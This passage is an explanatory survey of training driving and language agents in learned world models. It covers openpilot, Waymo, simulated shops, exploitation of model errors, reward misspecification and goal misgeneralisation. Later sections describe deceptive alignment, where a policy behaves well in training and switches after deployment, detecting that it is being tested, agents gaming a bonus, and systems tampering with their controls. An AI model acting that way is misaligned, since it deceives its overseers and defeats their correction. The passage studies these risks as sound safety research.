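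Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into openpilot on 21 September 2026. It covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes in which cars with openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven others. The regulator has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of them.

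So far the investigation provides no evidence for or against training in a learned simulator. One of the fatal crashes happened in February 2026, before the release of 0.11. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the car was running FrogPilot, a version of the software modified by a third party. The car hit an empty police car that had its emergency lights on. The regulator has not yet established which hardware and software were active in each crash, or decided whether there is a defect.

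openpilot was known to have difficulty with stopped vehicles. When the developers trained the part of version 0.10 that detects the car ahead, they cut the share of low-speed frames ignored in training from 78% to 52%, then tested the result in 25 CARLA scenarios with a stopped car. A related problem is that recordings of customers' driving contain few collisions, because people usually brake in time. If a policy drives smoothly on the highway in a world model trained on those recordings, that is weak evidence of how it will react to a stationary car.

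### Can a small policy cheat a large simulator?

On model exploitation, the developers claim in the release notes that as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator, "it won't cheat". They refer to the "Big World Hypothesis", the idea that the world is far too large for any agent in it to represent completely. The argument seems to be that a hand-written simulator makes simple, regular errors, such as a distortion that grows with distance, which a small network can learn to exploit. A large video model's errors are too varied for a small policy to memorise, so the policy would do better to learn how to drive. The developers add that neural simulators improve with more data and computation, and they show this for the quality of the generated images.

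Even a small policy can exploit a very large world model, because it needs to learn only one useful error, and that error can be simple. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller for Doom was far smaller than its world model, yet it learned to make simulated fireballs disappear. A driving policy would not need many parameters to learn that generated frames blur slightly whenever the car leaves its recorded path.

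Theory offers no guarantee either. In the earlier example of the robot on a ledge, a policy that can only choose between left and right picks the wrong side no matter how large the model is. The exploitability theorem also applies to large models, although the policies that a small network can represent may not meet its conditions.

An early experiment with simulated driving suggests that poor data coverage is a separate cause of failure. MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* (2019) describes a car at New York University that learned, in simulation, to make 90-degree turns into oncoming traffic. Its training data contained no comparable situations, and a larger simulator would not have supplied them. The researchers then penalised the car for entering situations with too little data, as MOPO later did for simulated robots, and it drove more safely in dense traffic.

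A weaker version of the claim is plausible, since a small policy may find fewer exploits than a large one, and better images leave fewer simple faults to find. To test this, the developers could hold the world model fixed, train policies of several sizes in it, including some larger than the model, and compare their scores there with their scores in MetaDrive or in a second world model trained on different recordings. If the claim is right, a gap between the two scores should appear only when the policy is larger than the world model it was trained in. A more direct test would be to check whether the policy's internal features reveal the car's distance from the recorded path when the scene gives no clue to it. Image quality is not a sufficient test, since a policy can exploit a fault that hardly affects the picture.

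Other features of the training may do more than the policy's size to prevent cheating. The policy imitates a plan instead of searching for high rewards, and the rollouts are short and have real frames at both ends. The learned simulator also generates every frame of a rollout, so on-path and off-path images probably differ less than they did in the re-projection simulator, where only frames on the human's path were free of distortion.

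### Long simulations that diverge

Before the 0.10 release, Schäfer warned that compounding error can make the company's learned simulator diverge, especially in long rollouts, because it learns to predict only one step at a time. He proposed having the simulator generate whole sequences during training and rewarding it for realistic ones, which would make training the simulator a reinforcement learning problem too.

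Version 0.11 uses a simpler remedy. During training, the developers vary the world model's noise-level input to make the model more tolerant of errors that accumulate over a rollout. The seven-second limit and the future anchor should also help. But the anchor has to come from a recording that shows where the drive went, and a simulation that has to run for minutes or follow a route nobody drove would have no such frame.

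### Rare events in Waymo's simulator

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a world model to simulate situations that its cars have rarely or never recorded. It announced the model on 6 February (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). According to Waymo (2026), the model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that its cars rely on. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

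Engineers can change how the car drives in a simulation, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. They can also rearrange the road, traffic signals and other road users, or describe a different time of day or weather in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because they start from real footage. It says longer scenes are harder to keep stable, and it uses a more efficient version of the model for them.

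Waymo presents the generated scenes as preparation for its driving system and as a stricter safety benchmark, and illustrates them with videos instead of error measurements. The error would be difficult to measure for the events that make the model attractive. If Waymo's cars have never met an elephant, Waymo has no lidar recording to compare with the generated one and no record of how an elephant reacts to an approaching robotaxi. The generated scene could still reveal that the car fails to slow down for a large unfamiliar object, but passing the test would show only that the car can handle an elephant as the model generates it.

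Engineers also have to think of a rare event before they can generate it with the model. Later in 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, the journalist Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In one incident, a robotaxi tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. That manoeuvre is far more common than an elephant on the road, but a robotaxi has to understand what the officer wants to respond correctly, and a realistic image of the scene doesn't provide that understanding.

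## Language agents trained in environments that a language model simulates

Waymo's model has to generate camera images and laser measurements, but for many computer tasks the environment consists of text. A *language agent* is a language model that carries out a task by writing commands, such as a web search or a click on a named button, and reading the replies. Another language model can write those replies, which lets developers train an agent without access to a real shop, office system or customer database. But the replies can be plausible and wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that completed 97% of its household tasks in such a simulation. The same commands completed only 3% of the tasks when repeated in the original environment.

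### A shop that exists only as text

The simulator draws each reply from a probability distribution over texts:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | d, hₜ, aₜ)

Here d is a description of the environment, hₜ contains the commands and replies so far, and aₜ is the agent's latest command. The predicted reply ôₜ₊₁ is added to the history, and the agent writes its next command. At the end of the attempt, the simulating model or a second model judges whether the agent has completed the task, and this judgment is the reward. The agent then learns from its simulated attempts through PPO or GRPO, as in other kinds of imagination training.

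Suppose an agent has to buy a red kettle for less than £30, and the only red kettle in the real shop costs £42. The agent searches for "red kettle". The simulator has no access to the shop's stock, so it generates a typical results page that includes a red 1.7-litre kettle for £24.99. The agent clicks on it and then on "Buy now". The simulator returns an order confirmation, and the judge records a success. Each page is consistent with the one before it, so nothing in the transcript reveals the mistake. In the real shop, the first click would fail because that kettle doesn't exist.

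The damage depends on what the agent learns from this. Searching, checking the price and buying is a sound routine in any shop, even if this kettle doesn't exist. But if the simulator always supplies a suitable item, the agent never practises what to do when the shop doesn't have one, such as trying other search words or telling the customer.

### Broad knowledge without a guaranteed memory

Dreamer's world model knows only what its recordings contain, whereas a language model has already read a great deal about shops, airlines and computer terminals. It can therefore simulate an environment from a few examples. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, show a simulator that receives a request for an airline customer's details without having a customer database. It works out part of the answer from the conversation and makes up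 the rest, including a date of birth and the address "123 Main St, New York". (An agent might recognise such placeholder data as a sign of a test, a problem discussed in the next section.)

Dreamer's recurrent network updates a memory at every step, while a plain language model has only the transcript. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes report.txt, after which the terminal prints nothing. If the agent tries to open the file many commands later, the simulator should return an error message, but to do so it must infer from the old command that the file is gone. A latent memory can also lose this information, but training pushes it to keep whatever later predictions need.

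The simulator also needs a detailed description of the initial state, such as the installed programs and existing files. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a simulator for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and web search, and called state "the bottleneck". Without a detailed initial state, the simulation becomes less accurate and agents gain less from practising in it.

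### Training in simulation, in reality and in both

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built a simulator named DreamGym on Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They had a language model explain why each command in recorded steps from real environments led to the reply it did, then trained the simulator to write an explanation before each reply. When the simulator runs, its input also includes the task, the history and the most similar steps from a store of past experience. Agents trained in DreamGym scored 63.9% on a shopping benchmark, but only 55.8% when the explanations were left out.

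The store starts with real recordings, and DreamGym keeps adding simulated ones. The simulated recordings can't correct the simulator as new real data does in a Dyna loop, and the simulator can use a page it invented as an example when it generates more pages.

Chen and colleagues trained three small language models as agents and tested them on WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebArena-Lite (realistic websites). The "real" environments here are the benchmarks' own programs. With GRPO, the agents completed these percentages of tasks:

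| Benchmark | Agent | Real training only (80,000 steps) | Simulated training only | Simulated, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.2 3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
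| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Simulated training alone came close to real training on WebShop and fell 3 to 9 points short on ALFWorld. It beat real training on WebArena-Lite, where real training hardly works because the sites are slow and hard to reset. Following simulated training with 5,000 real steps beat 80,000 real steps alone in eight of the nine rows, so a short real phase after simulation looks like the best use of a limited budget. The paper's text reports success above 30% on WebArena, but its table gives 9.1% to 14.5% for simulated training, so the 30% can only be a relative improvement. The label "simulated only" also doesn't count the real recordings used to train the simulator.

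Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as both simulator and judge, without any further training. Its prompt contained the tool descriptions, the reply formats and one sample attempt. Their agent, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, first imitated simulated office work and then practised by GRPO on tasks that involve a single application. They tested it on tasks with two or three applications:

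| Training after imitation | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so the agent trained in simulation completed only about two more tasks in the first group and three more in the second. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more informative feedback. The real program returns a short, fixed error message when a command fails. In one case, the simulator's message explained that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. The agent may have learned more from the simulator because it did not copy the real program exactly.

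*Qwen-AgentWorld* gives a similar result for web search. The simulator was trained on more than 10 million real trajectories, yet search was its weakest domain. A language model graded the simulator's replies by comparing them with real ones, and gave it 37.8 points out of 100 for search and 68.5 for software engineering. The Qwen team nevertheless trained a better search agent in simulation (50.3%) than with a live search engine (45.6%). They had instructed the simulator to make the tasks harder, for instance by returning partial results so that the agent had to keep looking. In some experiments they set the tasks in invented worlds, which keeps the agent from mistaking simulated facts for real ones.

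The simulator's accuracy still matters. The team also trained an agent in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. With the specialised simulator, the agent's scores on two benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores hardly changed (66.7 and 47.8).

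### Replaying the commands in the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how well actions chosen in the simulator work in the real environment. An agent attempts each task in the simulator, and the researchers then run the same commands in the real environment. They divide the success rate of these replays by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment and call the result the *consistency ratio*. A ratio near 1 means that commands chosen in the simulator succeed in the real environment almost as often as commands the agent chooses there.

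Their simulators are language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded attempts per environment. Long and colleagues ran the same test on their own system, Trace2Env, and on a simulator that relies only on its prompt. The first four rows below are averages over seven agents with the 7-billion-parameter simulator. SciWorld consists of simple science experiments, and TextWorld consists of text adventure games.

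| Simulator | Environment | Success in reality | Success in simulation | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned | TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |
| Prompted | ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
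| Prompted | SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Trace2Env | ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| Trace2Env | SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

The ratio doesn't measure the share of simulated successes that are real, because a task that fails in the simulator can succeed on replay. But Long and colleagues' figures put limits on that share. On the 100 ALFWorld tasks, at most 3 of the prompted simulator's 97 successes also succeeded on replay, compared with 73 to 85 of Trace2Env's 88. On the 40 SciWorld tasks, 15 to 18 of the prompted simulator's 37 successes did, compared with 19 to 24 of Trace2Env's 35.

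A single wrong reply from the simulator can ruin an attempt. In one case, the agent tried to set down a tissue box with the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't accept. The prompted simulator reported that the box was in place, and the rest of the attempt was based on that error. On replay in ALFWorld, the agent was still holding the box. If the agent relies on such a command in most tasks, one misunderstanding could explain much of the drop to 3%. Like the video models with weak action following, the simulator tends to show actions succeeding. Examples of similar commands don't necessarily help. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a model that had relevant examples and still predicted that the agent would pick up a soap bottle, when the real reply was "Nothing happens".

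Trace2Env addresses both the missing knowledge and the missing memory. A language model first turns recorded attempts into a reference document that lists the environment's commands, recurring rules and sample replies. During a simulation, Trace2Env keeps a separate list of what is currently true, such as which objects the agent holds. For each command, the simulator proposes a reply and changes to this list, and a program checks the changes against the known rules before accepting them. In the tissue-box case, Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's hands, and the agent found the valid command, "move". The method used 40 recorded ALFWorld attempts and did not train the simulator.

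Even the fine-tuned simulator did poorly on WebShop, because it can't predict what a search will return. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the consistency ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. In the kettle example, one real search would have shown that the kettle was missing.

A replay is also a stricter test than training requires, because it repeats fixed commands, while a trained agent reads the real replies and can change course. An agent can therefore learn useful habits in a simulated shop even if most purchases made there would fail when replayed in the real one.

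### Longer tasks and stronger agents

The replay results combine short and long tasks, so they don't measure the effect of length. Longer tasks probably transfer less well, but accuracy per step is a poor predictor of how much less. In a rough calculation like Lobel and Parr's, if each reply is independently correct with probability q, all n replies are correct with probability qⁿ. The fine-tuned simulator reproduced 98.6% of SciWorld's replies exactly, which gives 87% for 10 steps and 49% for 50. In ALFWorld, where it reproduced 99.87%, the formula gives 94% for 50 steps. But the formula gives only 3% for 10 steps of TextWorld, where 70.6% of replies matched, and the measured consistency ratio there was 0.92. Many of the mismatches must have been harmless differences in wording.

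Stronger agents mostly transferred better. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the seven, had ratios of 0.70 in SciWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop, compared with 0.88, 1.00 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that their simulators learned from GPT-4o's attempts at the tasks. A strong agent approaches a task much as GPT-4o does, while a weak one gives odd commands that rarely occur in those attempts. The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-5's 0.61 in WebShop. Training a SciWorld simulator on attempts by four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, but lowered Claude's from 0.87 to 0.75.

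None of these agents had trained in the simulator, so none had adapted to its errors. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) names "hallucination drift", a form of policy-induced shift, as a recurring problem when agents do train in a simulator.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through three rounds of training in a frozen web simulator. The agent was tested before training and after each round on 150 form-filling tasks, both in the simulator and in a real browser. Its success rate in the browser was 25.6% before training and 31.8%, 43.6% and 44.4% after the three rounds. The share of attempts that succeeded only in the simulator fell from 51.8% to 36.4% over the same training. By these figures, about 31% of simulated successes were matched in the browser before training, and about 54% afterwards.

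The browser attempts were not replays of the simulated ones, and they were scored differently. A language model judged the simulated attempts, while a program checked the form submitted in the browser. The browser also rejected badly written commands that the simulator had accepted, and the trained agent wrote fewer of them. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) suggests treating mismatches in observations, actions, transitions and rewards separately. Here, at least the actions and rewards differed. Unlike Kieto's early policies, this agent kept improving on real forms while it trained in simulation. But the training lasted only three rounds, included a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and ended with the agent still failing more than half of the real forms.

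## What changes when the policy becomes more capable

The web agent in *AdvSim2Real* was far from skilful when its training ended, so its progress is weak evidence of how a much better agent would do. As a policy becomes more capable, it may find more of the world model's errors, reach states that the recordings lack, plan further ahead, and recognise whether its situation is simulated. Experiments with learned world models show effects of stronger optimisation, new states and longer plans, but they rarely vary capability alone. The evidence on recognising simulations comes from other systems.

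### Stronger optimisation against the model's errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses how training amplifies the errors of a learned reward. It splits the reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1−α)s

Here q is the true quality of an output, s is a spurious feature that raises the reward r without raising quality, and α is the weight of the sound part of the reward. With a penalty of strength λ for departing from the reference policy, training weights each output's reference probability by exp(r/λ), as in *VLAW*. Outputs with a high s therefore gain probability quickly as the penalty weakens.

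The same arithmetic applies to a world model that overrates some behaviour. In the earlier example, the detour is worth 0.21 in both the model and reality, while the route through the table is worth 0.39 in the model and nothing in reality. Suppose the reference policy takes the detour 49% of the time, drives at the table 1% of the time, and otherwise stays parked. Weakening the penalty then has this effect:

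| λ | Detour | Through the table | Parked | Average return in the model | Average real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 42% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Optimising the policy a little in the learned model improves its real return, because the model predicts the detour correctly. With further optimisation, the return in the model keeps rising while the real return falls almost to zero.

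Experiments with learned world models show a similar rise and fall over training time, as in MOReL without its HALT state and in Kieto's loop without a reference-policy penalty. These policies were updated more times, but their networks were no larger. DreamerV3 did better with larger networks, but its world model grew along with its policy and kept receiving new data. These results therefore don't show how a larger policy would behave in a fixed world model, which is the subject of comma.ai's claim about simulator size.

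Zidan and colleagues note that optimisers which pass gradients back through the model can be very efficient but are more vulnerable to its errors. These gradients directly indicate which small changes in action raise the predicted return, even when the increase comes from a model error.

### Larger networks trained on a wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied capability directly, but in hand-written simulators with a wrong reward. They trained each policy on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want, and then scored it on the true reward. The simulators covered road traffic, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers changed four things:

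- the size of the policy and value networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator;
- the number of training steps;
- the precision of the actions, by rounding a car's acceleration more or less coarsely;
- the quality of the observations, by changing how many people the simulated COVID programme tested at random.

Pan and colleagues tried nine proxy rewards. With five of them, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was abrupt. They call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

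In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway drive at 25 metres per second and one car stands still on the slip road. The average speed is 23.8 metres per second. If that car merges and all 21 cars slow to 22, the average is 22. The proxy therefore gives a higher reward when the car stays on the slip road, even though it never reaches its destination.

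In the COVID simulator, the proxy left out the political damage restrictions can cause. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many patients needed intensive care. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might struggle to justify restrictions when the public could see little sign of an outbreak.

Tests on small networks would have given little warning of these changes. In most cases the proxy and the true reward also had a strong positive correlation, so seeing this on ordinary behaviour did not rule out a later failure.

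Greater capability was not always harmful. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points in the game. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Reference-policy penalties use a similar distance and may have the same weakness, since a large departure from the old policy may be an improvement or an exploit.

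Every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking, so abrupt changes of this kind could also occur in a learned world model. The experiments do not show this, because the simulations used the true dynamics.

### New states, and skill without the intended goal

Several learned world models, including those of Janner and colleagues and of Kieto, became less accurate as the policy moved beyond the models' training data.

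A planner can cause a similar shift without any change in the policy, as the errors of TD-MPC2's value network showed. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) measured the distance between the planner's actions and the policy's actions on eight tasks. Its method, which uses a diffusion model as the policy, reduced this distance significantly. The size of the shift therefore depends on how the agent learns as well as how skilled it is.

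An agent may also remain skilful in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, but in the tests it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The trained agent still handled the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

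Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was correct and the agent trained in the game itself, so this is neither reward hacking nor model exploitation. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured pursuing the coin. The deployment shift came from the researchers moving the coin, not from the agent's growing skill.

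The agent's value network had also learned the wrong goal. It gave high values to images from the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The value network gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The policy had therefore learned to go right, not to reach the wall that the value network had learned to value.

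More varied training helped. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct behaviour with a different approach, in which the agent kept learning on the test levels without receiving any reward information there.

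A learned world model would not remove the ambiguity by itself. If every recording shows the coin at the right-hand end, the model will put it there in imagined levels too, and a policy could train in them indefinitely without learning which goal the designers meant. The drone experiments by Zanatta and colleagues support varied training in a learned world model, but their single-layout policy seems to have failed because it lost skill, not because it skilfully pursued another goal.

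### Longer plans

A longer imagined rollout can connect an action with a reward that comes much later, but Gao and colleagues note that it also exposes the policy to compounding error and model exploitation. Among methods that use learned world models, long rollouts helped NEUBAY but harmed MBPO.

A simple calculation separates the effect of longer plans from that of a wider search. Suppose that all the candidate plans are equally good in reality and that the model's error in each reward is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over H steps, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.1√H. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the best-looking of five plans is overrated by 1.16 of these standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.24. The expected overestimates are:

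| Plans compared | 15 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 2.51 |

Making the plans four times as long doubles the overestimate, and comparing 200 times as many plans nearly triples it. In real models, the overestimate can grow faster with plan length, because errors compound instead of partly cancelling out.

Spieler and Behnke found little sign of exploitation under the mildest of these conditions, with five candidates and 15 steps. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts problems mainly when plans are long relative to the model's accuracy. A more capable agent that plans hundreds of steps ahead would need a much more accurate model to be as safe.

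### Recognising a simulation

comma.ai's early driving policies behaved differently in simulation and on the road because they relied on distortions in the simulated images. This required no understanding of training, only a visible difference between the two settings. The simulator was hand-written, but learned ones leave traces too. The training method in *Mismatched No More* relies on a classifier that learns to tell real transitions from imagined ones, and a language agent might grow suspicious of a customer who lives at "123 Main St, New York". A clear demonstration that a policy trained in a learned world model exploits such traces is still missing.

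Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a policy that behaves differently on purpose. They call a learned policy that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the one its developers train it for. In what they call *deceptive alignment*, it behaves well during training only to avoid being changed. They give three conditions:

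1. The policy's objective extends beyond the next update of its parameters, so that it matters to the policy what its later versions do.
2. The policy can represent the fact that training selects for a certain objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. The policy expects the threat of modification to end, for instance because training stops.

Their example is an agent on a small grid that plays two training episodes and then three after deployment. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, an update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B after deployment, it reaches B three times.

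The advantage depends heavily on telling the episodes apart. Suppose the agent can't, and goes to B with probability p each time. Its expected number of visits to B is

1 − (1−p)² + 3p(1−p)².

The first part counts the single visit of an agent that gets caught in training, and the rest counts the later visits of one that doesn't. The total peaks at only 1.13, when p = 5/9, or about 0.56 (the paper gives 0.61). At that p, training would catch the agent about 80% of the time. An agent that recognises deployment gets three visits and is never caught in training.

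Hubinger and colleagues list the move from simulation to the real world as one difference such a policy could detect. They doubt that developers could remove every difference, because even a longer running time or more stored memories might reveal that the policy has been deployed. If they are right, a perfect score in a world model would be poor evidence about such a policy.

The first premise is the weakest, because the usual training objective does not obviously create a preference about what happens after later updates. DreamerV3, for example, counts rewards only within an episode. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear when training would encourage longer-lasting objectives, and call their analysis speculative. They add that looking for chances to switch takes computation that an honest policy could spend on the task. But they also argue that tasks with consequences across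 episodes might encourage such objectives, and that the extra computation could be small on a difficult task.

We have better evidence about whether models recognise tests than about whether they have long-lasting objectives. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that language models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour. The CoinRun agent is not an example of deceptive alignment, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

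### States too harmful to visit

A Dyna loop corrects the world model after the policy has visited a state that the model predicts badly, and in some cases that visit causes serious harm. *RENEW* mentions a robotaxi that failed to represent a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. A loop could learn from a recording of that incident, but only after someone had been hurt. As policies become capable enough to control cars or heavy machinery, waiting for such recordings becomes less acceptable.

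Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose imagining dangerous states and asking a person to judge them before the agent acts. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Train a world model on recordings.
2. Search the model for trajectories whose labels would be informative.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
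4. Train several reward networks on the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. Let a planner act in the real environment, using the world model and the learned reward.

The search in step 2 looks for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model and λ controls how realistic it has to be. J takes four forms, each producing its own trajectories. It can favour disagreement between the reward networks, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or distance from anything already labelled. High predicted reward is especially useful against exploitation. If the reward networks wrongly approve of some behaviour, the search tends to find it, and the person can reject it before the agent tries it for real.

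Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that gave the correct labels. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started beside the goal in training but beside the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward model identified all unsafe states, and the agent never entered one. Two comparison methods could get labels only for states that the agent had visited in training. They learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

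The best value of λ varied between tasks. On the map, the method needed λ = 0, which allowed queries about places that no training trajectory would reach. In a car-racing game, it worked best when the search was limited to trajectories the world model could generate, since people may find impossible ones hard to judge. The experiments did not fully solve the safety problem, because the world model learned from random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead.

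### Apples near a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, in a simulated 3D arena that it sees through a camera. The arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings trained the world model. For the reward data, which took another 10 hours, a contractor watched short imagined videos and drew a reward curve for each, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the minimum when it came too close to the edge. The first 500 videos used random actions, and the next 200 came from a search for the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The agent compared 128 imagined trajectories of 100 steps each, carried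 out the first half of the best one, and planned again.

ReQueST's agent collected two of the three apples on average. R2D2, a model-free method, learned to collect all three, but fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. Across the three arena sizes, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with falls and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was not significantly less safe. The contractors had already marked the area near the edge as bad, so the model didn't need to predict a fall.

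This solution fails where no warning zone exists. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper makes a safe state unsafe almost at once. The method also requires people to recognise danger. The researchers expect that people can do this for current tasks, but warn that future systems might tamper with their own controls in ways people can't recognise.

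The agent also exploited a bonus of 100 that the researchers had added for eating an apple. A program awarded the bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, which caused the same drop, and then looked back to collect the bonus again. In other cases, imagined apples flickered in and out of view, or a long rollout degraded into a jumble of colours.

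In principle, developers could run the finished agent in the world model to check whether it is safe. Rahtz and colleagues say their model was not good enough for this because it did not stay coherent over a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough.

### Judging realism instead of reward

ReQueST uses people's answers to improve the reward, but doesn't correct errors in the world model. *RENEW* uses such answers to correct the world model. A person sees two imagined trajectories and chooses the more realistic one. If the person were instead asked which robot does the task better, they might choose the one that reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

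The model's own probabilities turn each choice into a training signal. If ℓ(τ) is the log of the probability that the model gives to trajectory τ, the predicted chance that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(τ₂) − ℓ(τ₁))).

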